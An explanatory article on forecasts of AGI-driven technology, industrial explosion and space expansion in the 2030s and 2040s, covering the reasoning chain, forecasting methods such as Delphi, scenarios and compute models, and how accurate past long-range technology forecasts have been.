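# Forecasting AGI-driven science, planet-scale technology and space expansion in the 2030s and 2040s

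## What these forecasts claim and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. Nobody has built it yet, but a fair number of AI researchers, forecasters and company heads expect it within years, and some of them expect the physical world to change very fast once it exists. In its strong form, the claim is that within a few years of taking over research, AI systems will develop molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule), Dyson swarms (vast numbers of solar collectors orbiting the Sun) and spacecraft that fly at close to the speed of light. If AGI arrives around 2030, this would all happen in the 2030s or 2040s.

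The research group Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), quotes a typical statement of this view by Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting. Cotra expects that a year or two after a large population of superhuman AI agents starts inventing things, it will likely have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Epoch AI splits the reasoning into two claims. The first is that AI gets better very quickly once it does all the work of AI research, and the second is that enough of these very capable AIs can build the technologies in a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first claim quite plausible and the second mostly unexamined. Some technologies are probably harder to develop than others regardless of who develops them, as a nuclear weapon is compared with an axe, and hardly anyone has worked out how hard a Dyson swarm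 would be by comparison.

People who run AI companies also talk this way, though more loosely. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told WIRED in 2025 about an era in which "we travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy", and added, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO Predicts AI-Powered Humanity Will Colonise The Galaxy Starting 2030*, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030". It's unclear whether "that" meant the colonising or the whole era of human flourishing he had just described. In a February 2026 interview with Fortune (2026), Hassabis put a "new golden era of discovery" 10 or 15 years away and said it would eventually allow travel to the stars. Such remarks show what some insiders have in mind, but they would be hard to judge right or wrong later. In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) make a more specific prediction,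 that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

### The milder claim and the sceptical one

A milder version says that AI will pack a century of technological progress into a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this with the last century run at ten times its real speed, starting in 1925. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The forecast is that AI would speed up whatever the world would otherwise have invented by 2125 in the same way. This does not by itself imply starships or a Dyson swarm within the decade, since those might take more than a century of ordinary progress.

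Sceptics expect growth to stay near its historical rate. The economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the US economy has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. The economics blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), plots this as a straight line through average US income since 1870, and the line fits well despite the Depression and the Second World War. Electricity, engines and computers all spread during those 150 years, and none changed the growth rate for long. Jones is only partly sceptical. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up, but he expects "weak links", the tasks that machines don't improve, to slow the acceleration.

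Economists as a group lean the same way, and more firmly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their forecast for US growth in 2050 was 2.5% a year. The median forecast rose to 3.5% when they assumed that by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. The economists were uncertain, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%, but even 7% is far below what a century in a decade would imply.

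The two camps are partly measuring different things. Economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of what a country produces. If machines make goods extremely cheap, the quantity produced can rise sharply while its money value does not, and Epoch AI points out that real GDP growth could fall under full automation. So a modest GDP forecast does not strictly contradict a forecast of vast physical output. Still, most of the economists in the survey were plainly not expecting a huge rise in physical output that GDP would fail to capture. The reasons they gave for their forecasts included slow adoption, the years it takes to build power plants and data centers, ageing populations, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a rich country.

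In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares views on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly the world changes once AGI exists. She measures this change by progress in physical technology. On the fast view, superhuman AI produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. Even on the slow view, where AI must first automate the production of chips and the machines that make them, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about AI risk expect no takeoff at all, with AGI only keeping 2% growth going a while longer or adding half a percentage point.

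Not every sceptic goes that far. Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the doubters, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Someone who thinks AI will transform science and industry, but that this will take until 2090, would still disagree with Cotra about nearly everything that matters for the 2030s and 2040s.

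### Intelligence, industry and a swarm of collectors

Much of the argument over dates comes from people using "AGI" for different things. Binder's practical test, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), is whether you could hand the system a task, as you would to a skilled employee or contractor, and expect competent work back. Binder judged in August 2026 that current systems were not close to this. Cotra complains that forecasters who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a weaker system in mind, which makes the gap between "AGI" and its large effects look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

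Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Epoch AI also uses an intermediate level, AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it borrows from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. This level is easier to reason about because people know roughly what a top expert can do. If a billion such AIs could build some technology in three years, a billion smarter ones presumably could too.

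An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say it starts once AI systems can themselves design and build more capable AI systems. Those systems then design still better ones, and capabilities rise ever faster for as long as the loop continues.

An industrial explosion is the same sort of loop in factories. Today, as Binder puts it, "you cannot manufacture new workers", so a country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff half of them. If robots run the factories and the factories make robots, that limit goes away, and output can be used to build more factories and robots. This does not depend on an intelligence explosion, since Binder's calculation assumes only AI that can do human work, with no superintelligence or new technology.

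The Dyson swarm is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described in 1960 how a civilisation might capture the whole energy output of its star. Dyson first described a "spherical shell", according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, and many readers pictured a solid ball around the star. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) recounts that Dyson corrected this the same year, calling a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible" and saying he meant a loose collection of objects, each on its own orbit. "Dyson sphere" and "Dyson swarm" often refer to the same thing, though some writers keep "sphere" for the solid version. A swarm could also be partial, such as a thousand collectors around the Sun, which would capture almost none of its light.

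Planetary technology here means industry and energy systems large enough to measure against the whole Earth's land, sunlight and minerals. A country can double its solar farms today without considering how much desert the planet has, but anyone building at planetary scale would have to consider such limits.

### How doubling works

Most of the large numbers in this subject come from repeated doubling. A quantity grows exponentially when it always takes the same time to double, and that time is its doubling time. Suppose one robot workshop can build a complete copy of itself every year, and every copy does the same. There are 2 workshops after one year, 4 after two years, and 1,024 after ten. Ten doublings multiply the starting amount by about 1,000, twenty by about a million, and thirty by about a billion.

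An amount N₀ with doubling time T grows in t years to N₀ × 2^(t/T). For modest growth rates, 70 divided by the yearly percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years, so an amount growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. This rule is less accurate at high rates, so the table below uses the exact formula.

| Yearly growth | What it corresponds to | Doubling time | After 10 years | After 20 years |
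|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US income per person since 1870 | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3.5% | Economists' median for the US in 2050, given rapid AI progress | 20 years | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 22% | A century of 2% growth packed into a decade | 3.5 years | 7 times | 52 times |
| 30% | The lower end of "explosive" growth in world output | 2.6 years | 14 times | 190 times |
| 100% | Binder's estimate for physical output in a fully automated economy | 1 year | 1,024 times | about 1 million times |

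The 22% row treats technological progress as economic growth so that the milder claim, a century of progress in a decade, can be compared with the others. This is a rough comparison, but it shows that the claimed pace is far faster than the surveyed economists expect and far slower than yearly doubling.

The doubling time matters much more than the starting size. If the first batch of robots is ten times smaller than assumed, growth makes up the difference in a little over three extra doublings. But if the doubling time is two years instead of the assumed one, a single workshop becomes 32 after ten years instead of 1,024, and the gap keeps widening. A lead can also matter a lot because growth compounds. Binder notes that if output doubles every year, a country two years ahead of an otherwise identical rival produces four times as much.

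Repeated doubling also reaches limits abruptly. Each doubling adds about as much as all the growth before it, so an industry that has used half of a fixed resource will use the rest in one more doubling, even if the first half took decades. Because doubling can't continue forever, a forecast that relies on it should include the point where it stops. Growth can also start slowly. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, because today's economy has very few robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce.

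Some forecasters expect growth faster than exponential, in which the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, the formula reaches infinity at the two-year mark. No physical quantity does that, so such a curve means that growth speeds up until something outside the formula stops it. Both of Cotra's takeoff views include a feedback loop of this kind.

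### The chain of premises

The full forecast, from today's AI to industry spreading through the solar system before 2050, rests on seven premises.

1. AGI arrives, and early enough to leave time for the rest.
2. AGI speeds up research, so that technologies which would have taken many decades come in years.
3. Automated industry multiplies: robots and factories build more robots and factories, with a short doubling time.
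4. Energy and materials allow this growth to continue to planetary scale.
5. Launch becomes cheap enough to put heavy industrial equipment into space.
6. Machinery multiplies in space, making copies of all its own parts from the raw materials of the Moon, asteroids or planets.
7. People permit all this, and enough of them want it to pay for it.

Each link can fail separately, with different results. If launch stays expensive, the Earth could still fill with automated factories while space stays nearly empty. If research speeds up but factories do not multiply, the world gets many new medicines and designs but produces them at roughly the old pace. The third link could hold even if the second failed, since Binder's automated economy grows using the production methods of 2017. Even if all seven links held, a solar system full of machinery might still not include a starship that can fly at near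 light speed.

The seventh premise applies at every step, and governments could act on it at any of them. Binder acknowledges that people may choose to forbid explosive growth, but he doubts every country would keep to the ban.

The timing of these forecasts depends mostly on the first premise. Binder says no one knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. If it comes in 2050, every forecast for the 2030s and 2040s that depends on AGI will be wrong, even if the other six premises are sound.

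## How long-range technology forecasts and scenarios are made

Claims about the 2030s and 2040s come as forecasts, projections, scenarios or plans, and people often mistake one for another. For example, a factory on the Moon that makes solar panels from lunar soil could appear in any of the four forms, shown below with invented numbers.

| Form | The lunar factory | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
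| Forecast | There is a 15% chance that a factory on the Moon will be making solar panels from lunar soil by the end of 2045. | Wait until 2046 and score it, ideally along with many other forecasts by the same person. |
| Projection | If rockets land 10 tonnes of equipment on the Moon in 2030, and the yearly amount doubles every two years, it will pass 1,000 tonnes, enough for a factory, in 2044. | Check whether landings doubled as assumed, and whether 1,000 tonnes was enough. |
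| Scenario | In 2036 two rival companies land robots near the lunar south pole. One goes bankrupt, the other buys its machines, and in 2044 the first panels come off the line. | Ask whether each step could follow from the one before. |
| Plan | Space agencies should pay for a pilot factory by 2035, so that a full-size one can open by 2045. | Ask whether it would work and whether it is worth the money. |

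Only the forecast includes a probability. The projection is conditional, so someone can accept it completely and still think the factory will never exist.

Authors use "forecasting" and "predicting" inconsistently. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used "forecasting" for mapping out possible futures and "predicting" for naming a single one, which is nearly the opposite of how most AI forecasters use the words now. Some works also combine recommendation and prediction. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the US and China agree to avoid a race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but also predicts what would follow once the deal was in place. The scenario is therefore mistaken if such a deal would soon collapse, but not if the deal simply never happens.

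### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times, separately and anonymously, and organisers show them a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. The research organisation RAND developed the method to address known faults of expert panels that meet in one room. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists these faults: a forceful member can sway the others, irrelevant talk can affect the outcome, and the group may settle on whatever view already prevails.

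Gordon and Helmer ran the best-known early study for RAND in 1963 and 1964. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half of those who answered were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel answered four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart, with around 15 replies per round.

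The science panel shows how it worked. In round one, the experts listed inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, which gave 49 items. In round two, they gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought the odds were even. In round three, the experts saw where the group agreed or disagreed, and anyone far from the majority had to give reasons. In round four, they saw the majority view again, this time with the minority's reasons. Two of the items went like this, with the middle half of the answers in brackets:

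| Round | Chemical control over hereditary defects | Widespread use of drugs that change personality |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| Three | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| Four | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The spread of the experts' forecasts on hereditary defects narrowed from 51 years to 20. On the second item, the median forecast moved 67 years earlier within a few months. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds to make it clearer, and some people had left or joined the panel. They guessed that the clearer wording had helped to narrow the range, but they could not explain the shift in the median.

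They also found that the spread of experts' answers was, on average, about as wide as the distance to the event. If the median expert placed something x years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran from about ⅔x to 1⅔x years. For a median of 2044 given in 2026, which is 18 years ahead, half of the experts would answer between 2038 and 2056. This spread measures only how much the experts disagree, and the true date could lie outside the whole range.

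Delphi's harshest critic, Sackman, also came from RAND. His *Delphi Assessment* (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and papers and concluded that the method produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He found that vague questions gave ambiguous results, experts often answered no differently from laymen, and hardly anyone checked the answers against outside evidence. Sackman wanted institutions to drop Delphi until someone had validated it, though he admitted that he had not proved most Delphi results wrong. Gordon and Helmer had partly conceded the point about group suggestion by describing the feedback as a mild, anonymous form of social pressure. When the range of answers narrows, the experts may have learned from each other's reasons or just moved towards the middle, and the results don't show which. Delphi also can't reveal inventions that none of the experts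 has thought of.

### Scenario planning

Scenario planners write several different futures instead of trying to find the most likely one. Herman Kahn pioneered the method at RAND early in the Cold War while thinking through nuclear deterrence, which had no past cases to learn from. According to the National Research Council, Kahn often began with a "surprise-free" scenario and then added surprises, because he knew that a future without any was quite unlikely. The oil company Shell later became known for using scenarios in its long-range planning, and climate scientists use a set of emissions scenarios that run to 2100.

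Scenario writers usually list the forces that matter most and are least certain, combine them in different ways, and write up the combinations that are internally consistent. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the UK government published in June 2026, combines six such uncertainties into five scenarios. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test possible policies against each one. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of several scenarios.

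A planner can also work backwards from a future, such as a world without oil, and ask what would have to happen to reach it. This method, called "backcasting", gives the planner signposts to watch for.

Scenario planning does not produce probabilities. If an author writes five scenarios, that does not give each a 20% chance, and the actual future may resemble none of them. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* still recommends the method for AI, as a complement to forecasting, because neither AI experts nor forecasting methods have produced reliable predictions.

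### Extending trends

In trend extrapolation, the simplest method, forecasters plot a quantity's past growth, extend the line, and read off the year in which it crosses some threshold. The standard example of its success is Moore's law, the long and steady improvement of computer chips. Moore's law may have held partly because it was famous. Gordon Moore remarked that it had become more or less self-fulfilling, because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

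Most technologies follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, so the early part looks almost exactly like endless exponential growth. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, a quantity that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential it started on, a gap that noisy data would hide. At half the ceiling the gap is 50% and obvious, but by then the quantity can double only once more.

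Long-range forecasts depend almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed that humanity's energy use would grow by 1% a year, which would make it equal to the Sun's entire output after 3,200 years (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024, *Projections of Earth's technosphere*). If energy use instead doubled every year, Binder's figure for a fully automated economy, it would reach that level in about 47 years. Both calculations are correct, but they leave out where the collectors needed to capture that energy would come from.

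AI forecasters extrapolate too. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete about half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that RAND published in April, calculates that week-long projects would come within reach in the late 2020s at this pace, or by late 2026 or early 2027 at a faster recent pace.

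### Models based on computing power

Compute-based models are meant to explain why a trend should lead to AGI. In the most influential, the 2020 report "Biological Anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, used this to estimate how much computing it would take to train a comparable AI, and projected when someone could afford that much, given falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was around 2050. Later analysts used newer trend data in similar models and got central dates around 2030.

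Estimates of how much computation the brain performs differ by several powers of ten. This uncertainty matters more to forecasters who expect growth in spending on computing to slow soon. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train leading models grows four- to sixfold a year. At fivefold growth, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate shifts the forecast by just over four years. But budgets cannot grow fivefold a year forever, and if computing doubled only every two years, the same error would shift the forecast by about 20 years.

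Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion. Under many sets of assumptions, going from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace researchers takes a few years, not decades. The result depends mostly on how quickly AI takes over research tasks, which nobody knows well. Sarma and colleagues note that no one has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model. Still, people who disagree can use the models to find which assumption they disagree about, which they can't do by comparing predicted dates alone.

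### Surveys and prediction markets

Another way to get a date is to ask people. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The median answer for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the two milestones sound nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues say in one place that the gap exists because full automation requires deployment as well as capability, but in another they attribute it to how the question was framed. If the second explanation is right, the survey doesn't tell us much about either date. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task had also been 2060 in a survey one year earlier.

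Prediction markets give people a financial reason to forecast carefully. In a simple market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Prices react to news within hours. But these markets work badly for distant events because traders' money is tied up until the question is settled. At 4% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in 20 years is worth only 46 cents today, so its price would badly understate the event's chances unless the market paid interest.

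Metaculus, a platform that scores forecasters without making them bet, avoids this problem. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But any such platform needs questions that someone can settle with a yes or no, so it has to replace "AGI" with a list of specific tests. Those tests are usually easier to pass than AGI is to achieve, so the dates are probably too early for broader definitions.

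### Building worlds a thousand years ahead

Haqq-Misra and colleagues wanted to know what Earth's technology might look like in 1,000 years, as a guide for astronomers looking for signs of technology on other planets. Established scenario methods cover years or decades, so the team built its own procedure.

They began with politics, economics and society. Power could be held by one actor, a few, everyone or no one; the economy could be one of scarcity or abundance; and society could be hierarchical or distributed. This makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. They then scored every pair of values for consistency from 0 to 3. The AI model Claude drafted arguments for and against each pair, but they made the final judgements themselves. Rule by one, for instance, doesn't fit with a distributed society. They removed every combination that contained a rejected pair, which left 3 of the 16.

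They did the same for technology, using five factors such as how far machinery has spread beyond Earth and how small it gets, which reduced 360 combinations to 11. So few remained because each combination of five values contains ten pairs, and one incompatible pair is enough to rule it out. Finally, they merged similar cases, joined the two sets into ten scenarios, and worked out the details of each world by asking how its people would meet their needs.

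Four of the ten worlds keep growing, three are stable without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, and one swings between growth and collapse. Only one grows fast enough that it could expand to other stars. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say they assign no likelihoods to the worlds, so this does not mean a 10% chance of interstellar expansion.

The procedure makes it harder to assume endless growth without noticing, as Kardashev did. But the results can be no better than the scores. In the three surviving social systems, abundance appears only together with rule by all and a distributed society. The scoring excluded a world in which robots produce plenty of everything and a small group controls them, which is the outcome the AI Futures Project fears from a race to superintelligence.

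### Scenario scrutiny and the conjunction fallacy

The AI Futures Project writes single, very detailed scenarios because, as its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains, many proposals sound fine in the abstract but fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. "Beat China to AGI" is one example. The slogan leaves out what the US would do with a one-year lead and how China would respond once it found out, but anyone writing the story has to decide both. Another useful check is whether each actor in the story follows its own incentives or conveniently does nothing.

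The group found a gap in its own scenario this way. While drafting, it wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development, then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and this also changed its recommendations for what governments should do now.

The main objection comes from psychology. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) starts from the rule that P(A and B) can't be greater than P(A), because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. People often break this rule, and Tversky and Kahneman found that experts do too. In one experiment, which the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* retells as a warning about futurists, one group of forecasters judged the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would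 suspend diplomatic relations, and another judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event was strictly less likely. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to believe.

A month-by-month account of the 2030s has hundreds of such details. Each makes the story more vivid, and each makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. (Multiplying out a whole chain of steps raises further problems, such as whether the steps are independent.)

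Defenders of scenarios reply that a scenario is a test of coherence, and that its author isn't betting on every detail. The AI Futures Project compares it to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. Having one doesn't mean the builder should get the contract, but being unable to produce one is a bad sign. I think this reply works for a plan like *AI 2040*, but less well for *AI 2027*, which the project itself describes as a "descriptive forecast". The project also concedes that writing a scenario can make its authors overrate its likelihood, because people judge easily imagined events to be more probable.

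If the invasion story made a break in relations seem more likely to the second group of forecasters, perhaps the first group had overlooked one way it could happen. The right response would have been to raise the estimate for a break *of any kind*. A good scenario of AI-driven industry can likewise help forecasters notice a route to a large outcome, even if they don't believe events will follow that particular route.

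### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering is the first method described here for assessing whether the technology could work. The engineer uses known physics to design a future machine in enough detail to check it, without predicting when anyone will build it.

Epoch AI cites two successful long-range forecasts. In one, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. His equation says that a rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 km/s, ignoring air resistance and other losses. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, so the full rocket must weigh about 12 times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but possible. With gunpowder, whose exhaust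 speed is roughly 1 km/s, it would have to weigh more than 70,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore work out, without building anything, that liquid fuels were feasible and gunpowder was not.

Arthur C. Clarke proposed putting three satellites above the equator, at the height where an orbit takes one day, about 19 years before the first geostationary satellite was launched. Each would appear fixed in the sky, and together they could relay radio, television and telephone signals around nearly the whole world.

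Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. This is a serious gap, because two successes show only that the method can work. To find out how often it works, someone would have to collect the designs that looked sound on paper and count how many turned out to be buildable, which Epoch AI's essay doesn't do.

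Even the successful forecasts came without dates. Tsiolkovsky's equation gave no reason to expect a rocket to reach space in 1944. One did so that year because Germany was at war and spent heavily on missiles. Similarly, the experts on Gordon and Helmer's weapons panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons they considered. Physics can show that a machine is possible, but the date also depends on how much work is left, who pays for it, and whether they start.

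Epoch AI's proposal of July 2026 tries to close part of this gap for technologies after AGI. It has three steps:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely. Epoch AI's example is an interstellar probe that lands in a new star system, copies itself from local materials, and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. Fix assumptions about the AI: how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, and what machinery they can control. One might assume AIs that can replace any remote worker, each running on a single H100, a common AI chip.
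3. Estimate how long these AIs would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

One of three objections Epoch AI answers is that people have done this already. It replies that they have mostly done something else. Economists estimate the effect on GDP, which doesn't show whether anyone can build a probe. Others point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly but not that factories can. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did work through the physics of replicating probes, and argued that humanity could launch a project within decades to settle the whole reachable universe, but they made no explicit assumptions about AI. The only public example Epoch AI knows of the work it has in mind is Binder's design for a solar power system that abundant robot labour could build and that could double within weeks.

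Epoch AI responds to the objection that the future is too uncertain by citing Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, and adds that showing a plausible pathway is easier than naming a date. That's true, but it also means a successful study could show that a technology is plausible without showing when it would arrive.

The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI's answer is to model AIs at the level of top human experts instead and treat the result as a minimum. A minimum doesn't set an upper limit, so even if those AIs couldn't build molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a superintelligence still might. In that case, the study would only show where the disagreement lies.

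If someone carries out all three steps and finds that a technology takes six years, the result is a duration counted from the arrival of the assumed AI. The technology would arrive in 2036 if AGI arrives in 2030, or in 2056 if AGI arrives in 2050, and in both cases only if work starts at once and funding continues.

### Capability and deployment

The April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues finds that much of the apparent disagreement between methods comes from people predicting different things. It separates three stages: an AI with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; companies build it into widely used products; and it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. AI researchers mostly forecast the first stage, and economists mostly forecast the last, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" can be consistent with one of "no major effect on jobs until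 2045".

The gap between the stages can be long. After American factories first adopted electricity, it took two to four decades for productivity to rise across the sector. Software spreads much faster, and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the old delays will apply.

Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, however. People with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions. Track records can't settle the matter either, because AGI hasn't arrived and none of the forecast dates for it have passed. The review rates specific dates as a weak signal, but the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as a strong one, because surveys, markets and models all show it. I'd trust that agreement a little less than the review does because, as it also notes,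 forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

Most of the evidence in the review concerns the first stage, AI that can do the work. Self-expanding industry and expansion into space come after the third stage. A company can copy a program to a million computers in a day, but people still have to build each factory, power line and launch pad, at least until robots can.

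## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Forecasts about 2045 can't be checked yet, but several teams have scored older forecasts whose target dates have passed. The share they judged correct ranged from 14% to 89%. Some of that spread reflects better forecasters or easier subjects, but a surprising amount comes from how each team defined "correct".

### Why scoring is hard

Vague wording causes much of the difficulty in judging old technology forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined old forecasts to find out how far the grant-maker Open Philanthropy could rely on new ones, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from the old ones. For example, in 1964 RAND's expert panels expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a reliable forecast may be wrong. They also expected a central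 data store with "wide access" by 1991. The early internet met that description if wide access means thousands of people, but the forecast missed by more than a decade if it means billions.

Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to score. Most old forecasters gave no probabilities, and being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Difficulty matters too, since anyone can build a good record with easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. A scorer could judge difficulty by comparing a forecast with what a simple trend line or an ordinary well-read person would have predicted at the time, but hardly anyone recorded those predictions.

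Estimates of accuracy also depend on which forecasts survive. People remember Arthur C. Clarke's forecast of relay satellites because it came true. Scoring every forecast in a document avoids this problem, but some still can't be checked because nobody kept the necessary figures. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) collected 761 usable forecasts but could verify only 435. The rest may have been more or less accurate than those he verified.

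Scorers also have to decide how to treat a forecast that comes true late. In 1972, forecasters expected carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast was wrong if judged by its deadline. Mullins instead counts a forecast as a success if the event happens within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. The horizon here was 28 years, which allows an error of about eight years. Carbon dioxide reached 380 parts per million around 2005, so the forecast passes under this rule. Both rules are reasonable, because a five-year error would matter little to someone planning sea walls but would lose a bet on 2000.

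### Computers and everything else

In 1967, the scenario planner Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each innovation on a five-point scale of "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". A forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better, so a forecast that was right but late counted as a miss.

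About 45% of the forecasts passed. The share was about 80% in computers and communication and below about 50% in every other field. The panel gave some of its highest ratings to the forecasts of widespread use of computers in business and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining ranked near the bottom.

Albright attributes the gap to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment had been getting better and cheaper for some time, and continued to do so. Forecasters in those fields mostly had to work out how people would use further improvements, while those predicting human hibernation had no similar trend to extrapolate.

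Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which could be a loose remark. But they followed the hundred innovations with 25 "less likely" ones, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83%, so they must have put the main hundred higher than that. Only 45% came true, so they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts about the same list in 1967, so there is no comparison to show whether 45% was a good score.

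### Does accuracy fall with distance?

Evidence on the accuracy of long-range technology forecasts is mixed. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) scored about 300 forecasts with the 30% rule and found that accuracy fell with the horizon. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 to 39% of those forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% did when they looked further.

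Mullins, who had worked on that study, then applied the same rule to long-range forecasts alone. The sample came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins dropped 12 extreme misses, which left 423 forecasts. Accuracy didn't fall as forecasts looked further ahead. About a third of the ten-year forecasts succeeded, as did about a third of those for 11 to 20 years ahead and 37% of those beyond 20 years.

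The 30% rule may explain some of this, because the error it allows grows with the horizon, from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine years for a 30-year forecast. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and still found a steep fall, so the samples must matter too. Nearly a third of the forecasts that Mullins verified were about population, which changes slowly. Technology forecasts did about as well as the whole set, at 37%, and economic forecasts did much worse, at under 20%.

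Mullins also compared methods. Forecasters who extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, and expert panels 17%. Mullins estimates that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, yet concludes that every method beats guessing. That doesn't follow, because Mullins tested only whether each method did significantly *worse* than guessing. With only 58 forecasts, 17% isn't significantly worse than 21%, but it is still lower. Muehlhauser doesn't find the 21% estimate convincing.

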